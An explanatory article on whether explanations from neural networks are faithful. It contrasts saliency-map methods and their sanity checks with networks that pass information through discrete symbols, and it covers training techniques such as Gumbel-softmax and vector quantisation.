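# Faithfulness of explanations from networks with discrete symbolic bottlenecks

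## What makes an explanation faithful, and what is a discrete bottleneck?

A discrete bottleneck is a point in a neural network where information can pass only as symbols from a finite vocabulary. The part of the network before that point must encode what it extracts from the input in a few symbols, and the part after it must compute the output from them. Some researchers build networks this way to study how languages arise. Others do it to get explanations, because if the network computed its output from the symbols, the symbols seem like a good explanation of that output.

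An ordinary neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic on long lists of numbers, using weights set by training rather than chosen by a person. Anyone with access can print the numbers, but cannot readily tell from them why the network approved one loan applicant and rejected another. Researchers have developed many methods for explaining networks. The explanations differ in whether they accurately describe what the network did, and a user cannot tell this just by looking at them.

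### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that the field was conflating two qualities of explanations. An explanation is *plausible* to the extent that people find it convincing, and *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output.

A faithful explanation can sound less plausible than an unfaithful one. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) mentions an automated screen for a clerk's job that rejected applicants who did not mention floor-buffing, a way of cleaning floors. If a rejected applicant asked why, "Your application did not mention floor-buffing" would be faithful but sound like a mistake. A hiring manager would probably accept "You have too little office experience", but that has nothing to do with what the system computed. The faithful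 explanation is more useful because it exposes a fault that somebody can fix.

Convincing but unfaithful explanations are easy to produce. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a network that is trained on human-written explanations to write a sentence explaining each output of another network. The training rewards sentences that resemble human explanations, but nothing ties them to the other network's computation. They then imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind in this case.

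An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. In their fictional example, a system explains its answers by highlighting words in a text. It highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking explanations more, so they make better decisions.

Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation will be perfectly faithful. An explanation approximates the process it describes, so it loses information and will diverge from that process on some inputs. They would rather researchers ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and task, and over which range of inputs.

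### Explanations added afterwards and explanations built in

A *post-hoc explanation* is computed for a model that was trained without it. The best-known kind is the saliency map, which scores how much each part of the input mattered to the output. A common method takes the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel or word, on the idea that a part matters if a small change in it would change the output a lot. Whether such maps show what the model computed is in dispute. Much of the method's appeal is that it works on almost any network, since most companies start with an off-the-shelf model and think about explanation later.

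The alternative is to make the explanation part of the model's architecture. In a decision tree, for instance, the path of yes-or-no tests that an input follows is both the computation and the explanation.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, made the best-known case for building explanations into the model itself. Rudin argues that if a post-hoc explanation were completely faithful to the original model, it would equal that model, and nobody would need the original. Every post-hoc explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and a user cannot tell where. A model whose form people can follow provides its own explanation, and Rudin argues that people should use only such models for high-stakes decisions.

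An explanation can closely match a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model computes them. Rudin gives an example from criminal justice. Most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal history but not race. Because both features correlate with race in the data, an explanation model could closely match the predictions with a rule that a person will be arrested because they are Black.

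Rudin argues that the usual objection to readable models, that they are less accurate, is a myth. She cites COMPAS, a proprietary risk score widely used in US courts. COMPAS requires more than 130 factors, yet it predicts rearrest no better than a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes. This evidence is strongest for tabular data whose columns already mean something to people, unlike raw images or free text.

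A more serious worry for discrete bottlenecks is that a network designed to be interpretable may still give unfaithful explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that designers who call a network "inherently interpretable" still have to prove it, by the same tests that post-hoc methods face. They cite attention, which assigns visible weights to the pieces of information a network combines. Many researchers took these weights for a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on them. Madsen and colleagues attribute the problem to designers usually constraining only part of a network. Attention weights are readable, but they apply to internal representations that an opaque network has already mixed together, so a high weight at one word's position doesn't necessarily mean that the word mattered.

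The field has nonetheless moved in Rudin's direction. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) reviews 273 studies from 2017 to mid-2025 that explain deep networks with rules, logic, programs or other symbols. Researchers extracted the symbols from a trained network in 79 of these studies, added symbolic knowledge during training in 71, and built hybrids of neural and symbolic parts in 123. Since 2020 the growth has come from designs that include symbols from the start, but researchers still measure the faithfulness of the resulting explanations in different ways.

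### A toy network for loans

A small example shows the parts of a discrete bottleneck. Suppose a bank has a network made of two pieces, a *sender* and a *receiver*. The sender reads a loan file, which contains payslips, account history and an application form, and outputs a single letter, A or B. The receiver takes only that letter as input and approves the loan exactly when the letter is A.

The letter is the *message*, and the set of available symbols, here just A and B, is the *vocabulary*. The bank gives each letter a *gloss*, a description in human terms: "steady income" for A and "no steady income" for B. When an applicant asks why the bank approved the loan, the bank answers that the network found a steady income.

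Only the channel between the sender and receiver has to be narrow. The sender can be arbitrarily large and opaque, and so could the receiver, though here it is a one-line rule. The receiver needs a letter from the sender to produce any output, whereas a saliency method is applied to an output that already exists.

### How much a message can carry

The unit for measuring such a channel is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Singling out one of four equally likely possibilities takes two such answers. A signal that does so therefore carries 2 bits, as in an example that Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) use in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*. Singling out one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂(N) bits. A message of L symbols, each from a vocabulary of size V, can take V^L different forms, so it carries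 at most

log₂(V^L) = L · log₂(V) bits.

In the loan network, L is 1 and V is 2, which gives 1 bit. Even if the file is fifty pages long, the receiver gets only the answer to one yes-or-no question about it.

The formula gives a maximum, reached only when the sender uses every message equally often. The actual average information per message is the *entropy*, H = −Σ p(m) log₂ p(m), where p(m) is the share of inputs that produce message m. If half of all applicants get an A, the entropy is the full 1 bit. If 80 per cent get an A, it falls to about 0.72 bits because an A is less surprising. If everyone gets an A, the entropy is zero and the letter carries no information.

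A message's capacity grows quickly with its length. Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, gave their sender a vocabulary of 10,000 symbols and messages of up to 14 symbols. That allows about 10^56 messages, or about 186 bits. This is still small for a neural network, where a layer of 512 32-bit numbers can hold up to 16,384 bits.

*Language Evolution with Deep Learning* (Rita, Michel and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off in choosing vocabulary size and message length. Larger vocabularies and longer messages can convey more concepts, while smaller vocabularies and shorter messages force the sender to compress, which pushes it towards a more structured code. Using the messages as explanations also requires a person to supply the glosses. Two letters need only two glosses, but nobody can write one for each of 10^56 messages, so with long messages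 people have to gloss the individual symbols and hope that they combine in some regular way.

### From signalling games to neural networks

The philosopher David Lewis introduced the arrangement of sender, message and receiver in his book *Convention* (1969), where he asked how a practice like driving on the right can hold without anyone having agreed to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) summarizes his analysis of a convention as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. Driving on the right is arbitrary because driving on the left would have worked as well, and it perpetuates itself because nobody gains by being the only one to switch.

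Lewis's *signalling game* applies the same idea to meaning. Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, describes a basic version in which nature picks one of several states of the world. The sender observes the state and sends a signal to the receiver, who observes only the signal and picks an act. Each state has one correct act, and both players score 1 if the receiver picks it and 0 otherwise.

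The signals mean nothing at the start. If the sender ends up using a different signal for each state, and the receiver responds to each signal with the correct act, the players have reached what Lewis called a signalling system. With three states, three signals and three acts, there are six such systems, one for each way of pairing signals with states, and all six score equally well. The meaning of a signal is therefore "purely conventional", in Skyrms's words. The players can instead settle into a *pooling equilibrium*, where the sender uses the same signal in every state, so the entropy of the messages is zero. The receiver then always picks the act that suits the most common state, and neither player can do better by changing alone.

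Lewis assumed rational players. Later versions, including Skyrms's, replaced rationality with evolution or simple learning. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, trained two neural networks to play a version with photographs of 463 kinds of object. The sender received two photographs, one of them the target, and produced one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. The receiver got the symbol and the same two photographs in random order, and had to pick the target. The only training signal was whether it picked correctly.

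After 50,000 training games the pairs succeeded 99 to 100 per cent of the time, but their codes varied a good deal. One design of sender used as many as 58 of 100 available symbols. A simpler design used only two even when it had 100 available, which can be enough because choosing between two pictures takes only 1 bit. Lazaridou and colleagues then grouped the objects by the symbol that most often went with them, and compared the groups with 20 human categories such as "weapon" and "mammal". In the best case 46 per cent of objects belonged to the majority category of their group, against roughly 19 per cent by chance, so the symbols corresponded only partly to human concepts.

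Havrylov and Titov moved from single symbols to strings. Their receiver had to find the target among 128 photographs, and the sender could not see the other 127, so the message had to describe the target well enough to distinguish it from whichever photographs accompanied it. The sender and receiver succeeded about 96 per cent of the time. When the researchers inspected a sample of the strings, they found that symbol 5747 went with pictures of animals when it came first, but with no category they could name when it came third.

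*Emergent communication* is the study of codes that networks develop in such games. *ELCC* (2024), a collection of these codes, makes the link to network design explicit. If the sender and receiver are treated as a single network, the game becomes an autoencoder (a network that has to rebuild its input from a compressed version) with a discrete bottleneck in the middle. Training it is tricky because the standard method relies on small, smooth adjustments, and a change from A to B is a jump. If the receiver has to make a decision instead of rebuilding the input, the network has the same structure as the bank's loan network.

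*A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024) lists explanation as a possible use of emergent communication. According to the review, an explanation should be causally related to the decision rather than a rationalisation after the fact, and messages inside the network are a natural candidate. When the review appeared, only one series of papers had tried this, using a medical image classifier that is internally a Lewis signalling game.

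### Two separate questions

In its answer to the applicant, the bank makes two claims that are easy to mistake for one. It says that the network approved the loan because the letter was A, and that A means a steady income. So for any explanation of this kind, we can ask whether the symbols cause the output and whether the human interpretation of the symbols is correct.

The causal question is about the receiver. One can investigate it by *intervention*, which means changing a symbol by hand and observing the output. For example, one can replace the A with a B, leave the file unchanged, and see whether the approval becomes a refusal. In the loan network, the approval does become a refusal, by construction.

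Whether the reading is true depends on the sender. The glosses are correct if the sender produces A for the files that show a steady income and B for the rest. Shea and colleagues argue that, in general, the information a signal carries about the world depends on how probable the various states are and on the sender's rule, not on how the receiver responds. Someone could therefore understand the receiver completely and still not know whether the glosses are right. This is true even when the symbols are familiar words. Havrylov and Titov also trained a sender to produce strings with the statistics of English captions, and they warned that the word "red" in such a string need not refer to red.

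If the bank had swapped its two printed glosses, every explanation it gave would be false. Yet the sender would still produce the same letters, the receiver would still approve the same loans, and intervening on the letter would still have the same effect.

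## Why is it doubted that saliency maps show what a model computed?

If the bank had bought an ordinary network, with no letter passing between two halves, it could still compute a saliency map for each decision and tell applicants which parts of their file scored highest. But it would first have to choose a saliency method, and these methods do not all measure the same thing.

### Three ways to score an input

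Write F(x) for the network's score in favour of its output, such as approving a loan, and x₁, x₂ and so on for the features of the input. The simplest saliency score for feature i is the derivative mentioned earlier, known as the *gradient*:

∂F/∂xᵢ.

The gradient can be zero for a feature that decided the outcome. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-feature example:

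f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x),

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Starting from x = 0, the output rises in step with x until x reaches 1, and then stays at 1. Let x be an applicant's income as a multiple of the bank's minimum. An applicant with x = 2 gets the full score of 1, and an applicant with no income gets 0. But the curve is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there is 0, and the map shows income as irrelevant to a decision that rested on nothing else. Such a unit is *saturated*.

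Sundararajan and colleagues proposed *integrated gradients* as a remedy. The user picks a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The method follows a straight line from x′ to x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has moved:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In the income example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so income gets a score of 1, which equals F(x) − F(x′). With several features, the scores always add up to this difference, a property called *completeness*.

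The third family of methods removes features and records how far the output falls. The simplest version, *occlusion* or leave-one-out, gives feature i the score

F(x) − F(x without i),

where "without" means putting in a stand-in such as a zero, a grey patch or a blank. This also gives income a score of 1. It goes wrong when features are redundant. If a payslip and a bank statement each prove the applicant's income, removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero.

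*Shapley values* deal with redundancy by removing features in combination. Starting from the baseline, the method restores the features one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in output. A feature's score is its average credit over all possible orders. The payslip and the statement now get half the credit each, because each comes first in half of the orders. But n features have n! orders, and even a small image has 10,000 pixels, so tools such as the widely used SHAP approximate the average. Integrated gradients, by contrast, need only 20 to 300 calls to the network.

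Saliency methods give different results even for trivial models. Suppose a model scores an applicant by the smaller of income and savings, min(x₁, x₂). The applicant has an income of 1 and savings of 3, and the baseline is 0 for both.

| Method | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Savings get zero credit in the first two rows because a small change in them never changes the minimum. Leave-one-out gives them full credit because removing them would reduce the score to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues compare integrated gradients with Shapley values on this function and call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other. Each row correctly measures something different, but an applicant who reads "savings: 0" can't tell what was measured.

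### Disagreement in practice

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) compared six explanation methods on four real datasets. For a neural network trained on a dataset of defendants and their COMPAS risk labels, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings of the seven features for some defendants. On news text, most pairs put fewer than one in ten of their top words at the same rank.

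Some pairs of methods did agree. On photographs, SHAP and LIME (which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input) ranked image segments similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. But the pixel rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had run into such conflicts at work. One had seen two explanations of the same loan denial that disagreed on whether a bankruptcy counted towards the denial or against it. In a separate survey, the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

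Disagreement between saliency maps alone doesn't prove any one of them wrong, since the methods define importance differently. Researchers needed other tests to find out whether a map describes the model at all.

### Randomising the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) starts from a weak requirement. If a map shows what a network has learned, it should change when someone destroys that learning.

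Adebayo and colleagues ran two tests in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (2018). In the first, they overwrote the weights of trained networks, including the image classifier Inception v3, with random numbers layer by layer, starting from the output, and recomputed the maps at each stage. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. They then compared its maps with those from a network trained on the true labels.

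The plain gradient and Grad-CAM, a method based on the last convolutional layer, both changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, barely changed even when every weight was random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no trained model.

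With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map after several layers had been randomised, although the signs of the scores had become unrelated to the original ones. This happens because the formula multiplies the gradients by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), so the picture remains visible even when the gradients are noise. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst judging by eye could accept a map from a network trained on random labels.

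Later work partly defended the methods that failed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the first test depends on the images. When only one of several objects in an image determined the label, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted that object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Binder and colleagues that some similarity scores stay misleadingly high after randomisation because structure from the input survives it. Failing the check is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it seemed in 2018. Passing is also only weak evidence in a method's favour, since the plain gradient passes even though it gives zero for a saturated unit.

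The checks have nevertheless become a minimum standard. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist, asks researchers to publish the results of at least one randomisation check and at least one faithfulness measure.

Other kinds of explanation have the same problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a neuroscience study in which a standard analysis of a dead salmon's brain scan found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper collects similar cases in which several methods for examining a neural network's internals produced plausible explanations of random networks. In its own demonstration, a simple classifier could partly predict the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of a language model with random weights. The paper recommends also running every analysis on a randomised network and believing only findings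 that go beyond the result from that network.

### Planting the right answer

A stronger test needs a model whose right explanation is already known. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) made such models in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* by planting shortcuts in training data. They inserted invented words into copies of film reviews and online comments, and made those words determine the label. In the simplest version, one word meant "positive" and another "negative". In harder versions, the label depended on whether two words occurred together, or on their order.

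The researchers then checked that the models used the shortcut. On test texts that all contained the planted words, these models scored close to 100 per cent, while models trained on the original data scored 50 per cent, which is chance. Nothing else in the texts could have revealed the label, so a faithful map had to rank the planted words at the top.

Whether a method found the planted words depended heavily on the model. One method ranked words by the length of the gradient at each word. For BERT, a transformer language model, its precision (the share of top-ranked words that were planted) was at least 0.99 in seven of nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. For an LSTM, an older kind of network, it was only about 0.5 in six of the nine. By contrast, multiplying the gradient by the input found single planted words perfectly in the LSTM, but its precision for BERT was between 0.29 and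 0.59.

Small settings mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging the components of BERT's gradient, instead of taking its length, brought precision below 0.5. With integrated gradients on long film reviews, precision for a single planted word was 0.99 with BERT's mask symbol as the baseline and 0.28 with the padding symbol. Another team had reported an accuracy of only 12 to 13 per cent at finding such shortcuts, which Bastings and colleagues attribute to the team averaging the gradient's components.

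These results support both sides of the dispute, though they come from only one trained copy of each model. A saliency method can be almost perfectly faithful for a given model and type of shortcut, but someone with a new model and no planted answer to check against has no way to know which method will be faithful.

### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that, for some questions, no method that is both complete and *linear* can be reliable across models. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, the method gives each feature the score it would get on its own. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

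When a model has only one feature, completeness fixes that feature's score at f(x) − f(x′), whatever the model does between the baseline x′ and the input x. Suppose the feature is income, the baseline is 0 and an applicant's income is 2. Model A's output rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the applicant's income. Model B's output rises from 0 at the baseline to 2 at an income of 1, then falls to 1 at an income of 2. Income scores 1 in both models, even though earning slightly more would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B.

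The main theorem extends this to many features. Suppose a user wants to decide between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near x, such as "rising" and "falling", using any rule based only on the attribution. The rule's specificity is its worst-case chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and its sensitivity is its worst-case chance of rejecting the first when the second is true. Then

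specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin flip does equally well, since both of its values are 0.5.

The proof requires a baseline that includes values outside the range the user is asking about. It also requires a set of possible models rich enough to combine either kind of behaviour near x with simple piecewise linear behaviour further away. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second requirement. Linear models do not, and the usual methods give correct answers for linear models.

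The theorem concerns the worst case, so attributions might be more reliable for networks trained on real data. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They checked whether attributions could reveal in which direction to change a feature, and whether they could reveal if the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to chance.

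The impossibility result is limited to questions about what would happen if a feature changed a little, and the plain gradient is perfectly accurate for these when the change is small enough. A Shapley value still correctly divides up the gap between an applicant and the baseline, but problems arise when people read it as advice on what to change. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on many altered inputs. In their example, with ten features and a limit on how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 runs detect a sensitivity more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms.

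### When removal is a fair test

A model's behaviour on altered inputs may be a poor guide to how it normally works. If a network was trained only on complete reviews and somebody blanks out half the words, its confidence may drop because the altered text lies outside its training distribution, even if the missing words were unimportant. This problem affects both removal-based saliency scores and the most common test of any saliency map, which deletes the top-ranked words and checks whether accuracy falls faster than it does with random deletions.

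Some researchers retrain the network on inputs with parts removed, but then they are measuring a different network. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, instead trained the model to handle such inputs. When they fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa, they left half of each batch of texts intact and masked a random share of the words in the other half, anywhere from none to all.

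Training with masking did not reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs across 16 datasets, but it made a large difference on masked ones. With every word masked, a normally fine-tuned model did worse than always guessing the most common label, a clear sign that the input was outside its training distribution. The model trained with masking did not fall below that baseline, and a statistical test confirmed that partly masked texts were within its training distribution.

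The researchers could now compare saliency methods on the model they wanted to explain. They masked words in the order each method ranked them and measured how much further accuracy fell than with random masking. On sentences from film reviews, the length of the gradient scored 12, integrated gradients 32 and leave-one-out 52, while gradient times input scored −4, which is worse than random. The last three scores are for versions that separate evidence for a label from evidence against it, which gives them an advantage over the gradient's length. Removal-based methods also have an advantage in a test that removes words. Even so, the experiment shows that someone who controls the training can make removal a meaningful test.

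In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) at Guide Labs, a company whose business is interpretable models, apply the same idea from the start of training. Their language model, Steerling-8B, is trained to reconstruct masked text, so its training includes masks throughout. They propose two conditions for a faithful attribution. Its scores must predict the effect of a change within a stated tolerance (*agreement*), and training must have covered that kind of change (*validity*). They argue that gradients fail agreement, because they describe tiny changes and people usually care about much larger ones, and that ordinary removal scores fail validity.

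The conditions are useful, but the paper is not independent support for the earlier criticism, since Adebayo and Madsen co-wrote the paper. Familiar masks also do not guarantee that feature scores will match the effect of removing features together. In the income and savings example, leave-one-out gives each feature a score of 1. Adding the scores gives a predicted drop of 2 when both features are removed, but the output falls by only 1.

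### Where the dispute stands

The newest experiments still give mixed results. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attribution scores for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of steering the model along those features. Scores from SHAP and integrated gradients correlated moderately with the size of the effects (about 0.26 to 0.28) but hardly at all with their direction.

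Researchers also disagree about how to measure faithfulness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. A map scores well on one of them, *sufficiency*, if the output holds up when only the highlighted features are kept. It scores well on another, *comprehensiveness*, if the output falls when those features are removed. Suppose a map highlights the payslip in the file where the payslip and bank statement each prove the income. The payslip alone is enough for approval, so the map's sufficiency is perfect. Deleting the payslip changes nothing, so the map does as badly on comprehensiveness as one that highlights an irrelevant page.

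Shanklin and colleagues conclude that anyone choosing between measures must justify the choice by how the explanation will be used. Their test case is the notice US lenders must send when they deny credit, which has to state the principal reasons. They examined a bank's proposed procedure for picking those reasons from Shapley-style scores and found that the legal setting justifies some of the procedure's choices but leaves others open.

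All this testing is necessary because a saliency map is calculated separately, and the model's output doesn't depend on it. If the bank deleted the map or replaced it with the output of an edge detector, the network would approve the same loans. In the network with the letter, however, the receiver's only input is the letter, so changing it changes the decision.

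## How is a network made to pass its information through discrete symbols, and what does it cost?

Choosing a letter makes the bank's network harder to train with the usual method, gradient descent. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to the derivative of the *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the output is. *Backpropagation* computes these derivatives by working backwards from the output through every operation in the network, so each operation needs a useful derivative, and choosing a letter does not have one.

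Suppose the sender scores A at 1.3 and B at 0.9 for some file, and transmits the letter with the higher score. If a small change in a weight raises A's score to 1.301, the sender still transmits A, the receiver still approves the loan, and the loss stays the same. The derivative of the loss with respect to that weight is therefore zero, even if the applicant later defaulted. A tiny change alters the letter only at an exact tie, where the output jumps and has no derivative. The receiver can learn in the normal way how to respond to each letter, but the sender gets no training signal about which letter would have been better.

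Researchers get around this either by trying out symbols and reinforcing those that work, or by replacing the discrete step with a smooth function for at least part of the training.

### Trying symbols out

In reward-based training, the sender outputs a probability for each symbol and draws one at random. Let p_θ(z) be the probability that a sender with weights θ gives to symbol z, and let f(z) be the loss once the receiver has acted on z. The method known as REINFORCE rests on an identity that Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, write as

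∇_θ E[f(z)] = E[f(z) ∇_θ log p_θ(z)].

The left side is the gradient of the average loss, which training needs. The right side requires only the loss that followed each symbol and the derivative of the sender's log-probability, so no derivative has to pass back through the symbol.

The estimate is correct on average but noisy. Suppose the sender transmits A with probability 0.6 for an applicant who will default, and the loss is 1 after A and 0 after B. Raising A's score increases the average loss at a rate of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. REINFORCE gives an estimate of 0.4 whenever the sender draws A and 0 whenever it draws B. These estimates average 0.24, but no single draw gives that value. Subtracting a *baseline* from the loss reduces the noise. With the average loss of 0.6 as the baseline, the two estimates become 0.16 and 0.36, which are closer together and still average 0.24 over the sender's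 draws.

*Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (2019) reports that Lazaridou and colleagues trained their picture-naming sender with REINFORCE. The paper also explores a hybrid that uses REINFORCE's gradient estimates only for the sender. Jang and colleagues note that REINFORCE's estimates get noisier as the number of dimensions in the sample grows, so the method is slow for large vocabularies.

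### Gumbel-softmax

Jang and colleagues proposed a smooth substitute for the random draw. For each symbol i, with probability πᵢ, the method first draws a random number uᵢ between 0 and 1 and converts it into *Gumbel noise*, gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ). It then adds the noise to log πᵢ. The symbol with the largest total is an exact random draw, so a symbol with probability 0.3 wins 30 per cent of the time. But picking the largest total is still a jump, so the method replaces it with a *softmax*, which gives every symbol a share:

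yᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ).

The *temperature* τ controls how close the result is to choosing a single letter. Suppose the bank adds a letter C for "income unclear", and the sender gives the three letters probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability π | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| log π | −0.69 | −1.20 | −1.61 |
| Random number u | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
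| Gumbel noise g | −0.19 | 1.50 | 0.37 |
| log π + g | −0.88 | 0.30 | −1.24 |
| Share y at τ = 10 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Share y at τ = 1 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Share y at τ = 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| Share y at τ = 0.1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

This draw selects B, although A was more probable. At τ = 1 the receiver gets a mixture of 20 per cent A, 66 per cent B and 14 per cent C. Raising the sender's log π for B increases B's share, y, smoothly at a rate of y(1 − y)/τ, which is about 0.23. At τ = 0.1 the mixture is almost pure B, but the rate is below 0.0001. If two letters had nearly tied, it would have been about 2.5. Lowering the temperature therefore makes messages more discrete but gradients more erratic. Jang and colleagues usually start with a high temperature and lower it during training. *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (2017) reports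 good results with τ fixed at 1 in training and discrete random draws at test time.

During training, then, the channel is not discrete. A choice among three letters can carry at most log₂(3), or about 1.6 bits, but the shares in a mixture are real numbers and can carry far more. Havrylov and Titov warn that a sender can use this extra capacity, and that a receiver trained on mixtures may behave differently when it gets discrete symbols. Van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, had the first of these problems with a related kind of softening. Their receiving network always learned to undo the softening, so no discrete coding took place.

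### The straight-through estimator

The *straight-through* estimator uses a real symbol on the way forward and a smooth stand-in on the way back. In the example, the receiver gets pure B, or (0, 1, 0), but the sender's weights change as if it had sent (0.20, 0.66, 0.14). A single line of code does this:

z = y + sg[hard(y) − y].

Here hard(y) is the pure symbol, and sg (*stop-gradient*) leaves a value unchanged but sets its derivative to zero. In the forward pass, the two y terms cancel and leave the pure symbol. In the backward pass, only the first y has a nonzero derivative.

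This keeps the channel discrete throughout training but makes the gradient incorrect. The receiver's part of the gradient comes from the pure symbol and the sender's part comes from the mixture, so the combined gradient is not the derivative of any single function.

Jang and colleagues compared these methods on two tasks with small images of handwritten digits: predicting the lower half of a digit from the upper half, and rebuilding a whole digit from a compressed version. The networks used layers of 20 symbols, each from a vocabulary of ten, and all had to use pure symbols at test time. Lower losses are better.

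| Method | Receiver's input in training | Loss, predicting the lower half | Loss, rebuilding the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Pure symbols | 73.1 | 110.6 |
| Straight-through | Pure symbols | 61.8 | 110.9 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | Pure symbols | 59.7 | 107.8 |
| Gumbel-softmax | Mixtures | 59.0 | 101.5 |

Training on mixtures gave the best result on both tasks. Using only pure symbols throughout reduced performance slightly on the first task and more on the second. *Emergent Quantized Communication* (2022) describes Gumbel-softmax as the default in research on emergent communication because it is easier to work with than reward-based training. The paper also lists drawbacks, including that its random sampling makes training less accurate and requires more computation.

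### Vector quantisation

Van den Oord and colleagues avoid random draws. Their sender outputs a vector z_e, and the network compares it with a *codebook*, a learned list of K vectors e₁ to e_K. The receiver gets the nearest entry in place of the sender's vector:

z_q = e_k, where k = argminⱼ ‖z_e − eⱼ‖.

The index k is the symbol. Suppose the codebook has two entries, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the sender outputs (0.9, 0.2). The squared distances are 0.05 and 1.45, so the receiver gets (1, 0), and the small difference between that entry and the sender's output is lost.

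Finding the nearest entry is another jump, and van den Oord and colleagues handle it with a version of the straight-through estimator. They compute the gradient at the receiver's input and copy it unchanged to the sender's output. The full loss has three terms:

L = task loss + ‖sg[z_e] − e_k‖² + β‖z_e − sg[e_k]‖².

The task loss trains the sender and the receiver but not the codebook, because the copied gradient skips it. The second term, the *codebook loss*, moves the chosen entry towards the sender's output, here from (1, 0) towards (0.9, 0.2). The third, the *commitment loss*, pulls the sender's output towards the entry, so that it doesn't drift away faster than the codebook can follow. Van den Oord and colleagues set β to 0.25 and found that anything from 0.1 to 2.0 worked about equally well. *Generative Models* (2026), a textbook, explains that one can also replace the codebook loss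 by setting each entry to a running average of the vectors assigned to it.

The commitment loss also makes the copied gradient more accurate. That gradient is computed at the codebook entry but applied to the sender's output, so it is an approximation. *Straightening Out the Straight-Through Estimator* (2023) explains that the loss reduces the error by pulling the two points together.

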